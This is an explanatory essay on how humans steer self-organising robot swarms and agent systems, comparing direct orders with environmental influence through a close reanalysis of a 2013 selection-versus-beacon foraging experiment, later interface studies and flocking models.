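# Explicit control and implicit cooperation: two ways for humans to steer self-organising multi-agent systems

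## What it means to steer a system that organises itself

A self-organising multi-agent system is a group of agents (robots, vehicles or computer programs) that behaves in an orderly way without anyone commanding the whole. Each agent senses what is near it, applies its own rules and acts, and the order comes from the agents' many interactions. Ant colonies and flocks of birds are the natural models, and engineers have tried artificial versions in search and rescue, ocean monitoring, transport and, more recently, software development. The people who depend on such a system usually want a particular result from it, and they have broadly two ways to get it. Explicit control means telling the agents what to do or how to do it. Implicit cooperation means changing the surroundings the agents respond to and leaving the decisions to them.

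An *agent* is a robot, vehicle or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. In the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's definition, as reported in the dissertation *Governing Governance* (2017), an agent also acts to meet goals, often ones that a designer gave it in advance. A *multi-agent system* is several agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another. Its members may include people, and the dissertation counts nation states and mixed teams of humans and robots as multi-agent systems.

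*Self-organisation* needs a more careful definition, because the problem of steering depends on it. *Self-organization in multi-agent systems* (Di Marzo Serugendo, Gleizes and Karageorgos, 2005) reported the outcome of eighteen months' work by a European group that wanted a common meaning for the word. It defines a self-organising system as one that changes its organisation "without explicit external command during its execution time". This definition still allows command from inside. A termite queen, for example, gives off a pheromone, a chemical signal, and its concentration determines how far from her the termites build their arches. Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues call a system with internal central control weakly self-organising, and reserve "strong" for systems with no central control, internal or external.

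*Emergence Versus Self-Organisation* (De Wolf and Holvoet, 2005) distinguishes two ideas that writers often treat as one. It defines self-organisation as a process in which a system acquires and keeps a structure without outside control. It defines emergence as the appearance of a pattern in the whole that arises from interactions among the parts and that no part represents. A traffic jam is emergent because no car contains a plan of it, and it persists while individual cars come and go.

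De Wolf and Holvoet point out that people can control the actions of such a system's parts but cannot control the whole, at least not directly. A traffic authority can act on cars or on the road, but not directly on the jam. Engineers also often cannot tell which individual behaviour would produce the group behaviour they want, as Kolling, Sycara and colleagues remark in *Human-Swarm Interaction*, a 2013 experiment with simulated robots. Many flocking algorithms came from watching animals, and the theory followed later. Some self-organising systems also settle into quite different patterns after a slight change in a parameter or a starting condition.

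If self-organisation excludes explicit command from outside, then a system that an operator rearranges by command is not, in that respect, organising itself. De Wolf and Holvoet allow data to flow in from outside as long as the decision on what to do next is made inside the system, and they require the system's boundary to be defined first. A computer that configures itself for a newly plugged-in device passes this test, but one whose user has to install the drivers does not. The test does not always give a clear answer, because some methods of steering a system by way of its environment are close to the line between data and instructions. A map entry that reads "dirty" is data, for example, but one that reads "come here and clean" is an instruction.

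Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, the first survey of the subject, give three reasons for people to intervene in a system that organises itself. An operator, the person who steers the system while it runs, can notice and compensate for weaknesses in the robots' autonomy, can have information that the robots cannot access, and can tell them when the goals change. The survey covers *swarms*, large groups of fairly simple agents that rely on local sensing and communication, but the reasons also apply to other agents.

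### A notation for the two ways

A small notation helps to keep the two ways apart. It is home-made for this comparison and comes from none of the works cited. An agent picks its action by the rule

*a* = π(*o*, *g*, θ)

where *o* is what the agent observes, *g* is its goal, θ (theta) stands for its parameters, such as a speed or the distance it keeps from its neighbours, and π (pi) is the program that turns all of these into an action *a*. What the agent observes depends on the environment, and the environment depends on what all the agents have done so far. Self-organisation happens in that loop from one agent's action to another agent's observation.

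An operator using explicit control either tells the agent what to do, by setting *g*, or tells it how, by setting θ, π or the action *a* itself. In implicit cooperation, the operator sets none of these. The operator changes the environment, which changes *o*, and the agent's own program determines how it responds.

In an invented example, 100 cleaning robots work in a building with ten equal rooms. The robots share a map that gives each room a dirt score. Whenever a robot finishes a job, it picks its next room at random, with a probability proportional to the room's score raised to the power θ. All scores and θ are initially 1, so each room gets ten robots on average. Then there is a party in room 1, and the building manager wants about a third of the robots there.

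The manager can order 30 robots to clean room 1, which sets their *g*. The other 70 keep spreading out over all ten rooms, seven to a room, so room 1 ends up with about 37. A person or program has to choose the 30 robots, reach them by radio and call them off afterwards.

The manager can instead raise room 1's score on the map from 1 to 5. Each robot's chance of picking room 1 becomes 5/(5 + 9), or 36%, so about 36 robots go there as they finish their current jobs, without receiving an order. That number varies more than it does under the orders. Its standard deviation is about 5 robots if they choose independently, compared with 2.5 under the orders, where only the choices of the 70 free robots vary.

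The two methods differ more when robots break down. If 20 of the 30 ordered robots fail, room 1 keeps ten assigned robots and about seven free ones until the manager notices. With the map, if any 20 robots fail, 36% of the remaining 80, about 29, still go to room 1. Forgetting is a bigger problem with the map. If nobody resets a score of 5, it keeps drawing a third of the fleet to a clean room, including robots bought after the party, unless the score fades or the robots lower it as they clean.

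The manager sets the parameter θ explicitly for every robot, but its effect still depends on the state of the environment. Raising θ from 1 to 2 while all the scores are equal changes nothing, since 1 squared is still 1. Raising it after the manager has marked room 1 lifts that room's share to 25/34, or about 74 robots.

### Stigmergy and artifacts

Agents influence one another through the environment whether or not an operator is there. The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this *stigmergy* in 1959, in work on termites. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism* (Heylighen, 2015) defines it as indirect coordination in which the trace an action leaves in a medium stimulates a later action. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026), which applies the idea to blockchains, lists the four components in Heylighen's account: an agent, a medium in which traces persist, the trace, and a stimulation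 rule that links traces to later actions. For a foraging ant, the medium is the ground, the trace is pheromone, and the rule is a tendency to follow the scent. A trace can be the work itself, such as a half-swept floor, or a marker left as a signal, such as a tick on the cleaning map.

The same components fit much current software. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) finds stigmergy among language-model agents, programs whose decisions come from a large language model with access to tools. One agent extends code that another has committed, and agents annotate shared files or add tasks to a common queue and take tasks from it. Agents do this among themselves, but people can also use it to steer them, because anyone who can write to the medium can leave a trace. Unless the designer has arranged otherwise, the agents respond to that trace as they would to one another's.

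The medium is often built for the purpose. In *Programming MAS with Artifacts* ("MAS" is short for multi-agent systems), Ricci, Viroli and Omicini use *artifact* to mean a device that agents use while the system runs, singly or together, to reach their own or their common objectives. *Artifacts in the A&A Meta-Model for Multi-Agent Systems* (2008) distinguishes agents, which take the initiative and are in charge of goals and tasks, from artifacts, which react. The cleaning map is an artifact, and so is a tuple space, a shared store where programs put records for other programs to read or take. An artifact has no *g* in the notation, but its design matters a great deal to anyone who steers through it. For example, if the map lowers every raised score by a tenth each hour, its designer has determined how long the effects of the manager's mistakes will last.

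### Four types of control

Kolling and colleagues sort the ways in which an operator can act on a swarm into four types, which the notation places as follows.

| Type of control | What the operator changes | Place in the notation |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between behaviours | The program that the robots run | π, explicit |
| Setting parameters | Numbers inside the program | θ, explicit in form but indirect in effect |
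| Influencing the environment | Real or virtual surroundings | *o*, implicit |
| Acting through leaders | The actions or tasks of a few chosen robots | *a* or *g* of the leaders, *o* of the others |

Switching is the simplest form of explicit control. The operator picks a behaviour, such as gathering, dispersing or flocking, from a library, and the robots run it on their own until the operator picks another. This puts little load on the radio link. The difficulty is knowing which behaviour suits the moment. In one study that Kolling and colleagues describe, people chose between dispersing and gathering for a simulated swarm that had to cover as much ground as possible among obstacles. Over 50 trials, their share of correct choices rose from 60% to 80%, so people can learn to predict what a swarm will do, at least with two options.

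Influence through the environment is the clearest case of implicit cooperation. The robots keep the rules they started with. The influence is tied to a place and persists, whereas a switching command is sent once and can be independent of location. Even here, the boundary with explicit control can be unclear. A beacon, a virtual marker that puts every robot within range into a set behaviour, changes the environment but works much like an order.

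The other two types, using leaders and setting parameters, fall between explicit control and implicit cooperation. The operator controls a leader robot explicitly by giving it orders, but influences the robots around it implicitly, because they respond to the leader's movement as they respond to anything else they observe. Sources disagree about how to classify parameter setting. The notation treats it as explicit control because the operator writes a number directly into each agent, but that number affects the whole system only through the interactions that follow. In a well-known model of animal groups, each animal avoids, aligns with or approaches its neighbours depending on which of three zones around it they occupy, and the sizes of these zones help determine which of four group patterns appears. In reporting their 2013 experiment, Kolling and colleagues describe parameter setting as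 arguably the most indirect influence of all, and *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) puts it in the same class as virtual pheromones and beacons.

Some designs use both at once. In a simulated drone system from the survey, the operator marks regions as hot, where targets are likely, or cold, and sets each drone's "conformity", which governs whether the drone acts on such marks. In the notation, θ then determines how much a change in *o* affects the drone's behaviour. The developers ran no user studies, so nobody knows whether operators could handle the combination.

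### How the operator's effort grows

Steering a swarm as a whole appeals largely because it might save the operator effort. Kolling and colleagues describe that effort with the notation computer scientists use for the running time of algorithms. If *n* robots work independently and each needs the same attention, effort grows in proportion to their number, written O(*n*). For example, when each robot needs one minute of attention after every nine minutes of working alone, one person can keep ten going, but twenty require a second person. Effort is constant, written O(1), if the operator can draw a region on a map and the robots work out the rest, because one action then commands any number of them. In the worst case, O(>*n*), effort grows faster than the number of robots because they depend on one another and the operator has to coordinate them, as when several push one box. If every pair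 may need coordinating, ten robots make 45 pairs and twenty make 190.

Constant operator effort is an aim that real missions often don't meet, because complex tasks usually lead the operator to divide the swarm. With *k* independent groups, the effort becomes O(*k*), or worse if the groups interfere with each other. Kolling and colleagues argue that the difficulty of influencing a swarm through its environment grows with the size of the area, not the number of robots. The building manager edits ten scores whether 100 or 1,000 robots read them, but would have more work in a building with 500 rooms.

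A robot that works alone tends to do worse the longer its operator neglects it, but a swarm may need time to settle after a command. A second command that arrives too early can break up a flock. Kolling and colleagues call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". The first evidence for it came from a simple target search, in which operators who issued commands frequently did worse than those who let the swarm adjust between commands.

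The O(1) argument is also only about the number of commands, not the strain of watching. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and asked which colour of drone had vanished. Accuracy fell when the number of drones increased by eight from one clip to the next, and rose when it decreased by eight. After small decreases, people tended to report at least as much workload as when the number stayed the same. The task is artificial, since software could flag a missing drone, but Hunt and colleagues cite earlier findings that operators often still need to look at individual robots, for instance to diagnose faults.

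Field experience is more encouraging. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the question in military exercises at US Army urban training sites. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports that one person can supervise that many ground and aerial robots. The hundredth robot may still add to that person's workload.

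### Other names, and another meaning of cooperation

Researchers use several names for roughly the same distinction. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) describe direct interaction as precise but mentally demanding and possibly hard to scale, and indirect interaction as easier to scale but sometimes slower and less intuitive. Their tablet interface combines the two. The user taps map cells that the robots should avoid, and swipes to push nearby robots in some direction. The 2013 experiment by Kolling and colleagues compares "intermittent" interaction, in which an operator selects some robots and switches their behaviour, with "environmental" interaction. In *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction*, Patel, Xu and Pinciroli distinguish robot-oriented from environment-oriented modes. In their user study on carrying objects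 together, the environment-oriented mode worked better than the purely robot-oriented one, which counts against any general rule that indirect methods are harder to use.

The words "explicit" and "implicit" can also mislead. The survey *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) uses them for coordination among the agents themselves, which need not involve human steering. Coordination is explicit when agents communicate directly and implicit when they work through a shared environment or behavioural rules.

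In the theory of adaptive multi-agent systems, "cooperation" is a technical term for an attitude of the agents towards one another. Picard and Gleizes, in *Cooperative Self-Organization to Design Robust and Adaptive Collectives* (2005), call an agent cooperative if it understands the signals it perceives without ambiguity, can use the information in its reasoning, and arrives at actions useful to others. They list seven ways to fall short, including ambiguity, conflict and uselessness, and the designer writes rules that let agents avoid or repair these situations. In their simulation, 300 robots carried boxes between two rooms through two corridors, each one robot wide. Robots that stored the places where they had met oncoming traffic moved at least 30% more boxes than robots that only had rules for getting out of a blockage, and the corridors became one-way although the robots had no representation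 of a corridor. Robots given a fixed route, coded by hand, did even better.

The designers built all of that cooperation into π before the robots started. *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems* describes similar work more generally, as reducing friction between the elements of a system and promoting synergy. Implicit cooperation, by contrast, is a relation between a person and the agents while the system runs. It requires only that the agents respond dependably to what they observe, not that they have any goodwill.

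### Questions for comparing cases

Robots that look for targets and programs that edit code have little in common, so comparing them requires asking the same questions of both. Five questions bear on the choice between explicit control and implicit cooperation.

- What must the human know? To give orders to selected robots, an operator has to know where the robots are. A signal that covers an area needs no such knowledge, but whoever sends it must know how agents respond.
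- How does the effort grow: with the number of agents, with the number of groups, or with the size of the environment?
- How precise and how fast is the influence? The cleaning robots came within a few of the wanted number under both methods, but with the map only as they finished their current jobs.
- How long does a mistake last? A wrong order may hold until someone withdraws it, and a wrong mark until someone removes it or it fades. The mark can also mislead agents that arrive later.
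- Who answers for the result? An order usually has a sender. A shared map may carry the marks of many people and programs, and the agents that read it may belong to somebody else. *Governing Governance* makes the choice of mechanism depend on how much control a stakeholder has over the agents, and an outsider who has none can neither give them orders nor easily take responsibility for what they do.

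## Ordering selected robots or placing beacons: a foraging experiment

In 2013, Kolling and colleagues published the first experiment to directly compare the two ways of steering a swarm. One group of operators gave orders to robots they selected on a screen. The other group placed beacons that changed the behaviour of any robot nearby. Both groups had the same robots, the same seven behaviours and the same task, and the people who gave orders scored about a quarter more. This is weaker evidence for explicit control than it looks, partly because a beacon is close to an order, and partly because the robots often did better when nobody steered them.

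### The task

The task was a simplified search mission in a simulator. Objects, drawn on the screen as people, appeared at random places on a square map, about one every four seconds. Each held between 1 and 50 units of information. Robots close to an object collected its information and relayed it to a base in the top right corner, and the operator's score was the number of units collected. An object with no robot in collecting range lost half a unit per second. About 75 objects, holding roughly 1,875 units in all, appeared in a five-minute mission.

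An object with 25 units was worthless after 50 seconds if no robot reached it, and a robot needed 80 seconds to cross the map. Operators therefore had to spread the robots out before they knew where the next object would appear. Once in place, ten robots from a swarm of 100 could empty a 25-unit object in 12.5 seconds. To lose nothing, an operator would have had to cover the whole map and keep five sixteenths of the swarm collecting at all times. Even a perfect strategy would have lost something, because the robots started near the base and needed at least 115 seconds to reach the far end.

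Two robots could exchange messages only within a set range and with no obstacle between them, so information reached the base, and orders reached the robots, only through an unbroken chain of robots. If a robot lost its connection to the base, it disappeared from the operator's screen and wandered at random. To prevent this, the software blocked any movement that would break a protected link. Operators could protect every link or only the minimum needed to keep the network connected. The second option left the robots much freer to move.

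The experiment used five maps: an open square, two rooms, a space cluttered with obstacles, a structured space with narrow corridors and rooms, and a mixture of clutter and structure. Operators could see the first four maps in advance but had to explore the fifth.

Kolling and colleagues tested swarms of 50, 100, 150 and 200 robots to find out whether larger swarms are harder to steer. They made the robots in larger swarms weaker so that the swarms' total capabilities would be roughly equal. Each robot in a swarm of 50 could sense and communicate up to 60 grid squares away and collect 0.4 units a second, while each robot in a swarm of 200 managed 25 squares and 0.1 units. Ignoring overlaps, the 200 robots could sense about 30% less ground in total than the 50, but this probably mattered little, because a simple autonomous swarm scored about the same at all four sizes.

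The 32 participants came from the University of Pittsburgh campus, and most were students. They trained for 25 minutes and then completed seven missions, four of which varied the size of the swarm. Each person used only one of the two control methods, and the published statistics imply 16 people per method.

### Selection control and beacon control

Five of the seven behaviours were simple: stop, come to a point, leave a point, move in the same direction, and wander at random. The other two were algorithms from control theory. "Rendezvous" has robots agree on a meeting place and gather there, and "deploy" spreads them evenly over open ground. All robots began by wandering.

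With *selection control*, the operator drew a box around some robots, as in a strategy game, and picked a behaviour for them. The robots stayed selected until the operator cleared the selection, so the operator could give them another order wherever they had gone. This works only if the system can address individual robots. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) point out in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* that most research on steering swarms assumes it can.

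With *beacon control*, the operator placed a circular marker on the map and chose its range and behaviour. Every robot that came within range switched to that behaviour, and where beacons overlapped, the closest one took effect. Operators could place any number of beacons and move, resize, change or remove them.

*Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis, 2012), an earlier paper on the same experiment, explains the difference in terms of persistence. A selection persists over time but not in space, because the same robots stay under control as they move. The reverse is true of a beacon, which stays in place while robots come and go. If every robot has to take a safe path around an obstacle, an operator can lay out beacons once to guide all the robots that arrive later, whereas with selection the operator has to select each group as it arrives. But if only one group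 has to do several things in a row while moving, it is easier to keep that group selected.

Kolling and colleagues illustrate the difference by counting actions. Suppose an operator wants robots to stop beside an object until it is empty and then wander off. With beacons, this takes three actions per object, regardless of the number of robots: placing a "stop" beacon, switching it to "random" when the object is empty, and removing it. For 75 objects, that makes 225 actions, or one every 1.3 seconds for five minutes.

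With selection, the number of orders grows with the number of robots, because robots reach an object at different times and the operator has to stop each of them on arrival. If *k* robots arrive one by one, the operator needs *k* orders to stop them and one more to release them all. Four arrivals per object would require 5 × 75 = 375 orders per mission, and eight would require 9 × 75 = 675. These values of *k* are invented, and each order also requires drawing a box. If the robots all arrived together, two orders per object would be enough, and selection would take less effort than beacons. Beacons therefore save effort mainly when many robots arrive at the same place at different times.

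In the 2013 paper, the autonomous rule that the operator is supposed to be copying also sends robots towards any object they can sense. A "stop" beacon doesn't do that, but a "come" beacon with a range equal to the robots' sensing range would. Using one also takes three actions, so the count is still 225.

### Results with 100 robots

Nobody came close to 225 actions. The averages for missions with 100 robots were as follows, and all four differences were statistically significant.

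| Average per mission | Selection | Beacons |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 779 | 627 |
| Instructions given | 56 | 39 |
| Robots affected by each instruction | 10 | 30 |
| Changes of behaviour among the robots | 428 | 1,027 |

Beacon operators gave fewer instructions, but each one affected three times as many robots. As a result, a robot changed its behaviour every 29 seconds on average, compared with every 70 seconds under selection. Some of these changes were probably accidental, because robots could wander into the range of a beacon meant for others.

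Kolling and colleagues suspect that many of the changes did harm. Beacon operators whose instructions affected more robots tended to score lower (correlation −0.45), and there was no such pattern with selection. Weaker operators may simply have placed broader beacons, so the correlation doesn't prove that broad beacons lowered scores. But the suspected harm fits the task, because most objects were gone within a minute, and a "stop" beacon that the operator forgot to remove would keep trapping robots at an empty spot. The cleaning map in the invented example had the same problem when nobody reset a room's score.

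Obstacles lowered scores with both methods. On the four maps with obstacles, selection averaged 719 and beacons 590. The analysis showed no sign that obstacles hurt one method more than the other.

### When nobody steered

Kolling and colleagues also let the swarm work on its own, with a simple rule: wander at random, move to any object within sensing range, and stay until it is empty. The swarm averaged 847 over all five maps, more than either group of operators. On the maps with obstacles it averaged 695, slightly below the 719 for selection. They take this as a sign that people are generally poor at this kind of task but adapt better than a simple rule to complicated surroundings.

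The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because the paper also reports results as a share of all the information that appeared, and these shares don't quite agree with the scores. The table shows the shares for 100 robots. The last three rows are autonomous swarms.

| | Open | Two rooms | Cluttered | Structured | Both, unknown map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
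| Selection | 49.0% | 37.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.5% |
| Beacons | 38.4% | 32.8% | 30.6% | 30.3% | 33.6% |
| Wandering only | 64.3% | 43.6% | 33.6% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Wandering and seeking objects | 67.9% | 49.3% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 32.7% |
| Spreading out and calling neighbours | 75.0% | 51.0% | 60.4% | 40.0% | 61.2% |

By this measure, the wandering-and-seeking rule did slightly better than selection on the four maps with obstacles, averaging 38% against 36%. This may be because the rule changed between the two papers. The 2012 paper reports the same scores of 847 and 695, but it describes robots that don't seek out objects and only stop when they happen to be near one. Either one description is inexact, or the scores belong to the older rule and the shares to the newer one. In either case, the difference between 719 and 695 is weak evidence. On the last three maps, the shares for the two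 human groups and the two wandering swarms did not differ significantly.

All robots wandered at the start of a mission, so the "wandering only" row represents an operator who never touched the controls. Swarms that only wandered did better than those controlled by selection on the first two maps. They also did better than those guided by beacons on every map except the structured one, where the beacons were ahead by about one percentage point. The beacon operators seem to have gained almost nothing from their work, although the comparison is a little unfair because the autonomous swarms always used the loosest setting for the communication network and operators may have chosen tighter ones.

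The most successful algorithms moved the robots as if forces acted on them. Robots moved away from one another and from walls, which spread them through the map, and towards any objects they sensed. In the version in the last row, a robot that had found an object also called its neighbours over until ten were collecting there. That swarm collected 40% to 75% of the information, depending on the map.

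Kolling and colleagues did not expect people to beat an algorithm written for exactly this task. They argue that an operator is useful because real missions bring surprises that no programmer has prepared for, and because a person may still have to judge whether a camera image shows a victim. This seems right, but the experiment gave operators little chance to show it, because the goal never changed and every object was labelled with its value. The operators' main advantage over the robots was an overview of the map.

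*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) describes two other experiments, which suggest that how much the operator intervenes matters. In one, operators could either send robots to chosen points or leave them to an algorithm that dispersed them. The robots needed human help where there were many obstacles and narrow passages, but operators who intervened too much never gave the algorithm time to work. In the other, a simulated colony had to choose the best of several sites. Light influence from the operator worked best when information about the sites was reliable, and heavy influence worked best when that information was wrong or incomplete.

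### Larger swarms

Scores fell as swarms grew. On the cluttered and structured maps, where the size varied, the straight lines that fit the data best are

selection: score = 734 − 0.81*m*

beacons: score = 759 − 1.47*m*

where *m* is the number of robots. Going from 50 robots to 200 therefore cost about 122 points with selection and 220 with beacons. The autonomous swarm's score did not change significantly, so the loss seems to come from the difficulty of steering. Operators didn't give more instructions in larger swarms. Each instruction simply affected more robots, which made control coarser.

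Kolling and colleagues conclude that selection scales better than beacons, but the evidence is weak. The published test statistics imply a standard error of almost 0.4 for each slope. The difference between the slopes, 0.65, is only about 1.2 times its own standard error and could easily be due to chance. The paper's broader analysis of variance, which also included the autonomous swarm, found no significant interaction between control method and swarm size. Each regression also appears to treat 64 missions as independent, although only 16 people flew them.

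The averages for each size, again as shares of the available information, show where the steeper slope comes from.

| Robots | Selection | Beacons |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.0% | 39.2% |
| 100 | 35.5% | 30.4% |
| 150 | 28.1% | 25.5% |
| 200 | 31.2% | 27.1% |

With 50 robots, the beacon operators did better than those who selected robots. They fell behind at 100, and the gap did not widen in larger swarms. The line for beacons is steeper largely because of their good result in the smallest swarm. Something may change between 50 and 100 robots, such as how many robots a typical beacon affects by accident, but the difference could also be noise.

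There is better evidence that the two methods suit different operator habits. With selection, the correlation between the number of instructions and the score was 0.11 for 50 robots and 0.79 for 200, so busier operators tended to score higher in the largest swarm. With beacons, the correlation stayed low, at 0.09 for 200 robots. Kolling and colleagues conjecture that beacons are the more scalable method "if used in its full potential", because good placement then matters more than constant activity. That conjecture is about trained operators, and the experiment had practically none. Although both papers use the same data, the 2012 abstract mentions a potential for scaling beacons to larger swarms, while according to the 2013 abstract, selection scales better.

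Later papers have not always reported the result accurately. Roundtree and colleagues present the conjecture as a finding when they write that beacons became more advantageous as the swarm grew. A 2018 survey, *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, cites the experiment as showing that workload did not change much with swarm size, but the experiment counted instructions, which are at best a rough measure of workload. Patel and colleagues say that acting through the environment did worse especially in clutter and with many robots, but the gap in the share of information collected was about twice as large on the open map as on any map with obstacles. In a 2017 overview of the field, Andreas Kolling concluded more modestly that beacons are harder to use and that controlling a swarm effectively matters more than being able to scale it up.

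A large swarm is not always hard to steer. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports online experiments in which people without special training controlled up to 500 simulated robots that all obeyed the same input. But one shared input can't send some robots to an object while others hold the network together. Hunt and colleagues note that it is impractical to state a general limit on how many robots one person can manage, because the number depends so much on the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

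### Why the beacons did worse

Kolling and colleagues think that beacons require more training. A wrong beacon keeps affecting new robots, while a wrong order affects only the robots that receive it. However, a skilled operator can use many beacons to set up a sequence of instructions in advance, and 25 minutes of practice may not be enough to learn this.

The paper includes a small test of the training explanation. Two experienced operators who had helped design the interface also ran the seven missions, one using selection and the other using beacons. In the four missions with 100 robots, the selection expert collected 62% of the information on average and the beacon expert 42%. The novices averaged 40% and 34% on the same maps. The gap was therefore 20 percentage points for the experts and only 6 for the novices, the opposite of what the training explanation predicts. This is very weak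 evidence, because each method had only one expert and one of them may simply have been the better operator. The beacon expert did better than the selection expert in one mission, with 150 robots on the cluttered map.

The task may matter more than the training. Beacons are useful when many robots must do the same thing in the same place for a long time, as in the example of the safe path around an obstacle. In this experiment, objects appeared at random places and soon vanished, so a beacon at an object was useful for well under a minute. Doorways and corridors stayed in place, but there is no sign that beacons were relatively better on the maps that had them. Kolling and colleagues did not run what would be the fairest test, a mission in which robots repeatedly pass through the same few places.

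A more basic problem with reading the result as evidence against implicit cooperation is that a beacon works much like an order. It changes the robots' virtual environment, but a robot within range doesn't weigh it against anything else. In the notation introduced earlier, both methods set π, the program that the robot runs. They differ in whether the operator picks robots directly or by choosing a place. The experiment provides good evidence about that choice for novices on this task, but little evidence about steering that leaves decisions to the agents.

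A closer test would change only *o*, what the robots observe, and leave π as it was. For example, the operator could add virtual objects to the force field that the best autonomous swarm used, so that robots were drawn towards an area but still kept their distance from one another and from walls. An operator's mistake would then be only one influence among all the things the robots sensed. Nobody seems to have tried this on the foraging task, or to have repeated the original comparison with trained operators.

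### Later experiments with other tasks

Patel and colleagues designed their 2019 study partly to find out whether the foraging result depended on the task, so they had robots carry an object together. Ten people with no experience of the system used a tablet to get the object into a goal region. In one condition they could only move up to four real robots by hand. In the other they could also drag a virtual copy of the object to its destination and let the robots work out how to bring it there. The median number of interactions was 52 in the first condition and 1 in the second, where participants also reported less mental effort.

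This huge difference is unsurprising, because the robots already had a program for carrying things and one condition made no direct use of it. It shows that the 2013 result doesn't hold for every task. But dragging the object is again not quite implicit cooperation, even though Patel and colleagues call it environment-oriented, because the user states the goal and software turns it into movement targets for the robots. In the terms used here, the experiment compares explicit control over what to do with explicit control over how to do it.

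Virtual walls come closer to implicit cooperation. In *Omnipotent Virtual Giant for Remote Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019), Jang, Hu and colleagues asked ten people in virtual reality to distribute 50 simulated robots over three areas that needed 25, 15 and 10 of them. The robots drove straight ahead until they met an obstacle and then turned in a random direction. With one strategy, participants could only pick robots up and put them down elsewhere. With the other, they could also draw walls, for instance to close off an area that already had enough robots. Drawing a wall adds an obstacle, which the robots avoid as they would any other, without receiving an order.

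Walls reduced the average number of interactions from 27.5 to 21.4 but raised the average time from 270 to 313 seconds. Jang and colleagues suggest that switching between two similar tools confused people, and the developers were also slower with walls, because turning the drawing mode on and off takes time. Neither average is precise, since there were ten participants and their times varied by more than a minute. Still, the pattern fits the view of Wattearachchi and colleagues that indirect methods take less work but can be slower. Their own experiment can't test this, because all 31 participants had both kinds of control at once.

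Operators with less to do may also pay less attention. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019) reports a follow-up in which 28 people, working in pairs, used eight real robots to build a simple structure. In one condition, the first operator could only move objects and the second could only move robots. In the other, both had all the controls. The operators limited to moving objects had much less to do than their partners, and nearly all of them found this less mentally demanding than having all the controls. They also paid less attention to what was going on, which Patel and Pinciroli call being "out of the loop". The division of labour may partly explain this, because the first operator handled rough transport while the second had to place the objects precisely. But somebody who makes one gesture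 and then watches for several minutes may be slow to notice when a robot fails.

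## Steering a flock through leaders and predators

An operator can also explicitly control a few members of a swarm and implicitly influence the others, which respond by their own rules. How well this works depends largely on the followers' rules, which many studies have taken from one model of fish schools and bird flocks.

### The flocking model

*Collective Memory and Spatial Sorting in Animal Groups* (Couzin, Krause and colleagues, 2002) simulates groups of 10 to 100 animals that all follow the same rules and have no information about the group as a whole. Each animal has a small zone of repulsion around it, surrounded by a zone of alignment and then a zone of attraction. The two outer zones have a blind spot behind the animal.

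Every tenth of a second, roughly the reaction time of a fish, each animal goes through five steps.

1. If it has neighbours in the zone of repulsion, it chooses the direction that leads away from them and ignores everyone else.
2. If that zone is empty, it adds up the headings of its neighbours in the zone of alignment (*d*ₒ) and the directions towards its neighbours in the zone of attraction (*d*ₐ). It chooses the direction ½(*d*ₒ + *d*ₐ), or just one of the two if the other zone is empty.
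3. A small random error shifts the chosen direction.
4. The animal turns towards that direction, but no faster than its maximum turning rate.
5. It moves forward at a constant speed.

Suppose an animal is heading north. One neighbour, in its zone of alignment, is also heading north, and another, in its zone of attraction, is due east. The animal chooses to head north-east. At a typical turning rate of 40 degrees per second, the 45-degree turn takes just over a second, and by then its neighbours have moved and it has chosen again several times.

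The group takes one of four forms, depending mainly on the widths of the two outer zones. With little or no zone of alignment, the animals form a disordered cluster that hardly travels, like a cloud of midges. A narrow zone of alignment inside a wide zone of attraction produces a torus, a ring of animals circling an empty centre, as barracuda and tuna sometimes do. A wider zone of alignment produces a mobile group whose members head the same way but keep changing places, like a flock of birds. An even wider zone of alignment produces a group so strictly parallel that its members hardly change places. When both zones are narrow, the group will probably break up.

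A group's shape depends on its history as well as on the widths of the zones. Couzin and colleagues slowly widened the zone of alignment while the simulation ran. The disordered cluster turned into a torus when the zone's outer radius approached 1.5 times the radius of repulsion, and into a parallel group beyond 2.5 times. When they narrowed the zone again, the group stayed parallel until the ratio fell below 1.5 and then became disordered, without ever forming a torus. At twice the radius of repulsion, the group could be either a torus or a parallel flock, depending on whether the zone was being widened or narrowed. An operator who steers by setting parameters would have to know what the group was doing before.

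### How few informed members it takes

In 2005, Couzin, Krause and colleagues, in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, used a simpler version of the model, with alignment and attraction in a single zone, to study groups in which only some members know where to go. An informed animal combines the direction *d* that it gets from its neighbours with its own preferred direction *g*:

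*d*′ = (*d* + ω*g*) / |*d* + ω*g*|

Both *d* and *g* have length 1, and the weight ω (omega) determines how much the preference counts. If the neighbours' influence points north and the animal prefers east, a weight of 0.5 makes it aim 27 degrees east of north, and a weight of 1 makes it aim north-east. The other animals have no preference and can't tell which of their neighbours are informed.

Groups headed in the right direction more accurately as the share of informed members rose, but the gain soon levelled off. Larger groups needed a smaller share for the same accuracy. In groups of 50, the gain levelled off at around five informed members. At that number, a higher weight ω made the group much more accurate but also more likely to split, because the informed animals pulled away from the rest. With 1, 10 or 25 informed members, ω had much less effect. Couzin and colleagues compare their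 result with honeybee swarms, in which about 5% of the bees can guide the rest to a new nest.

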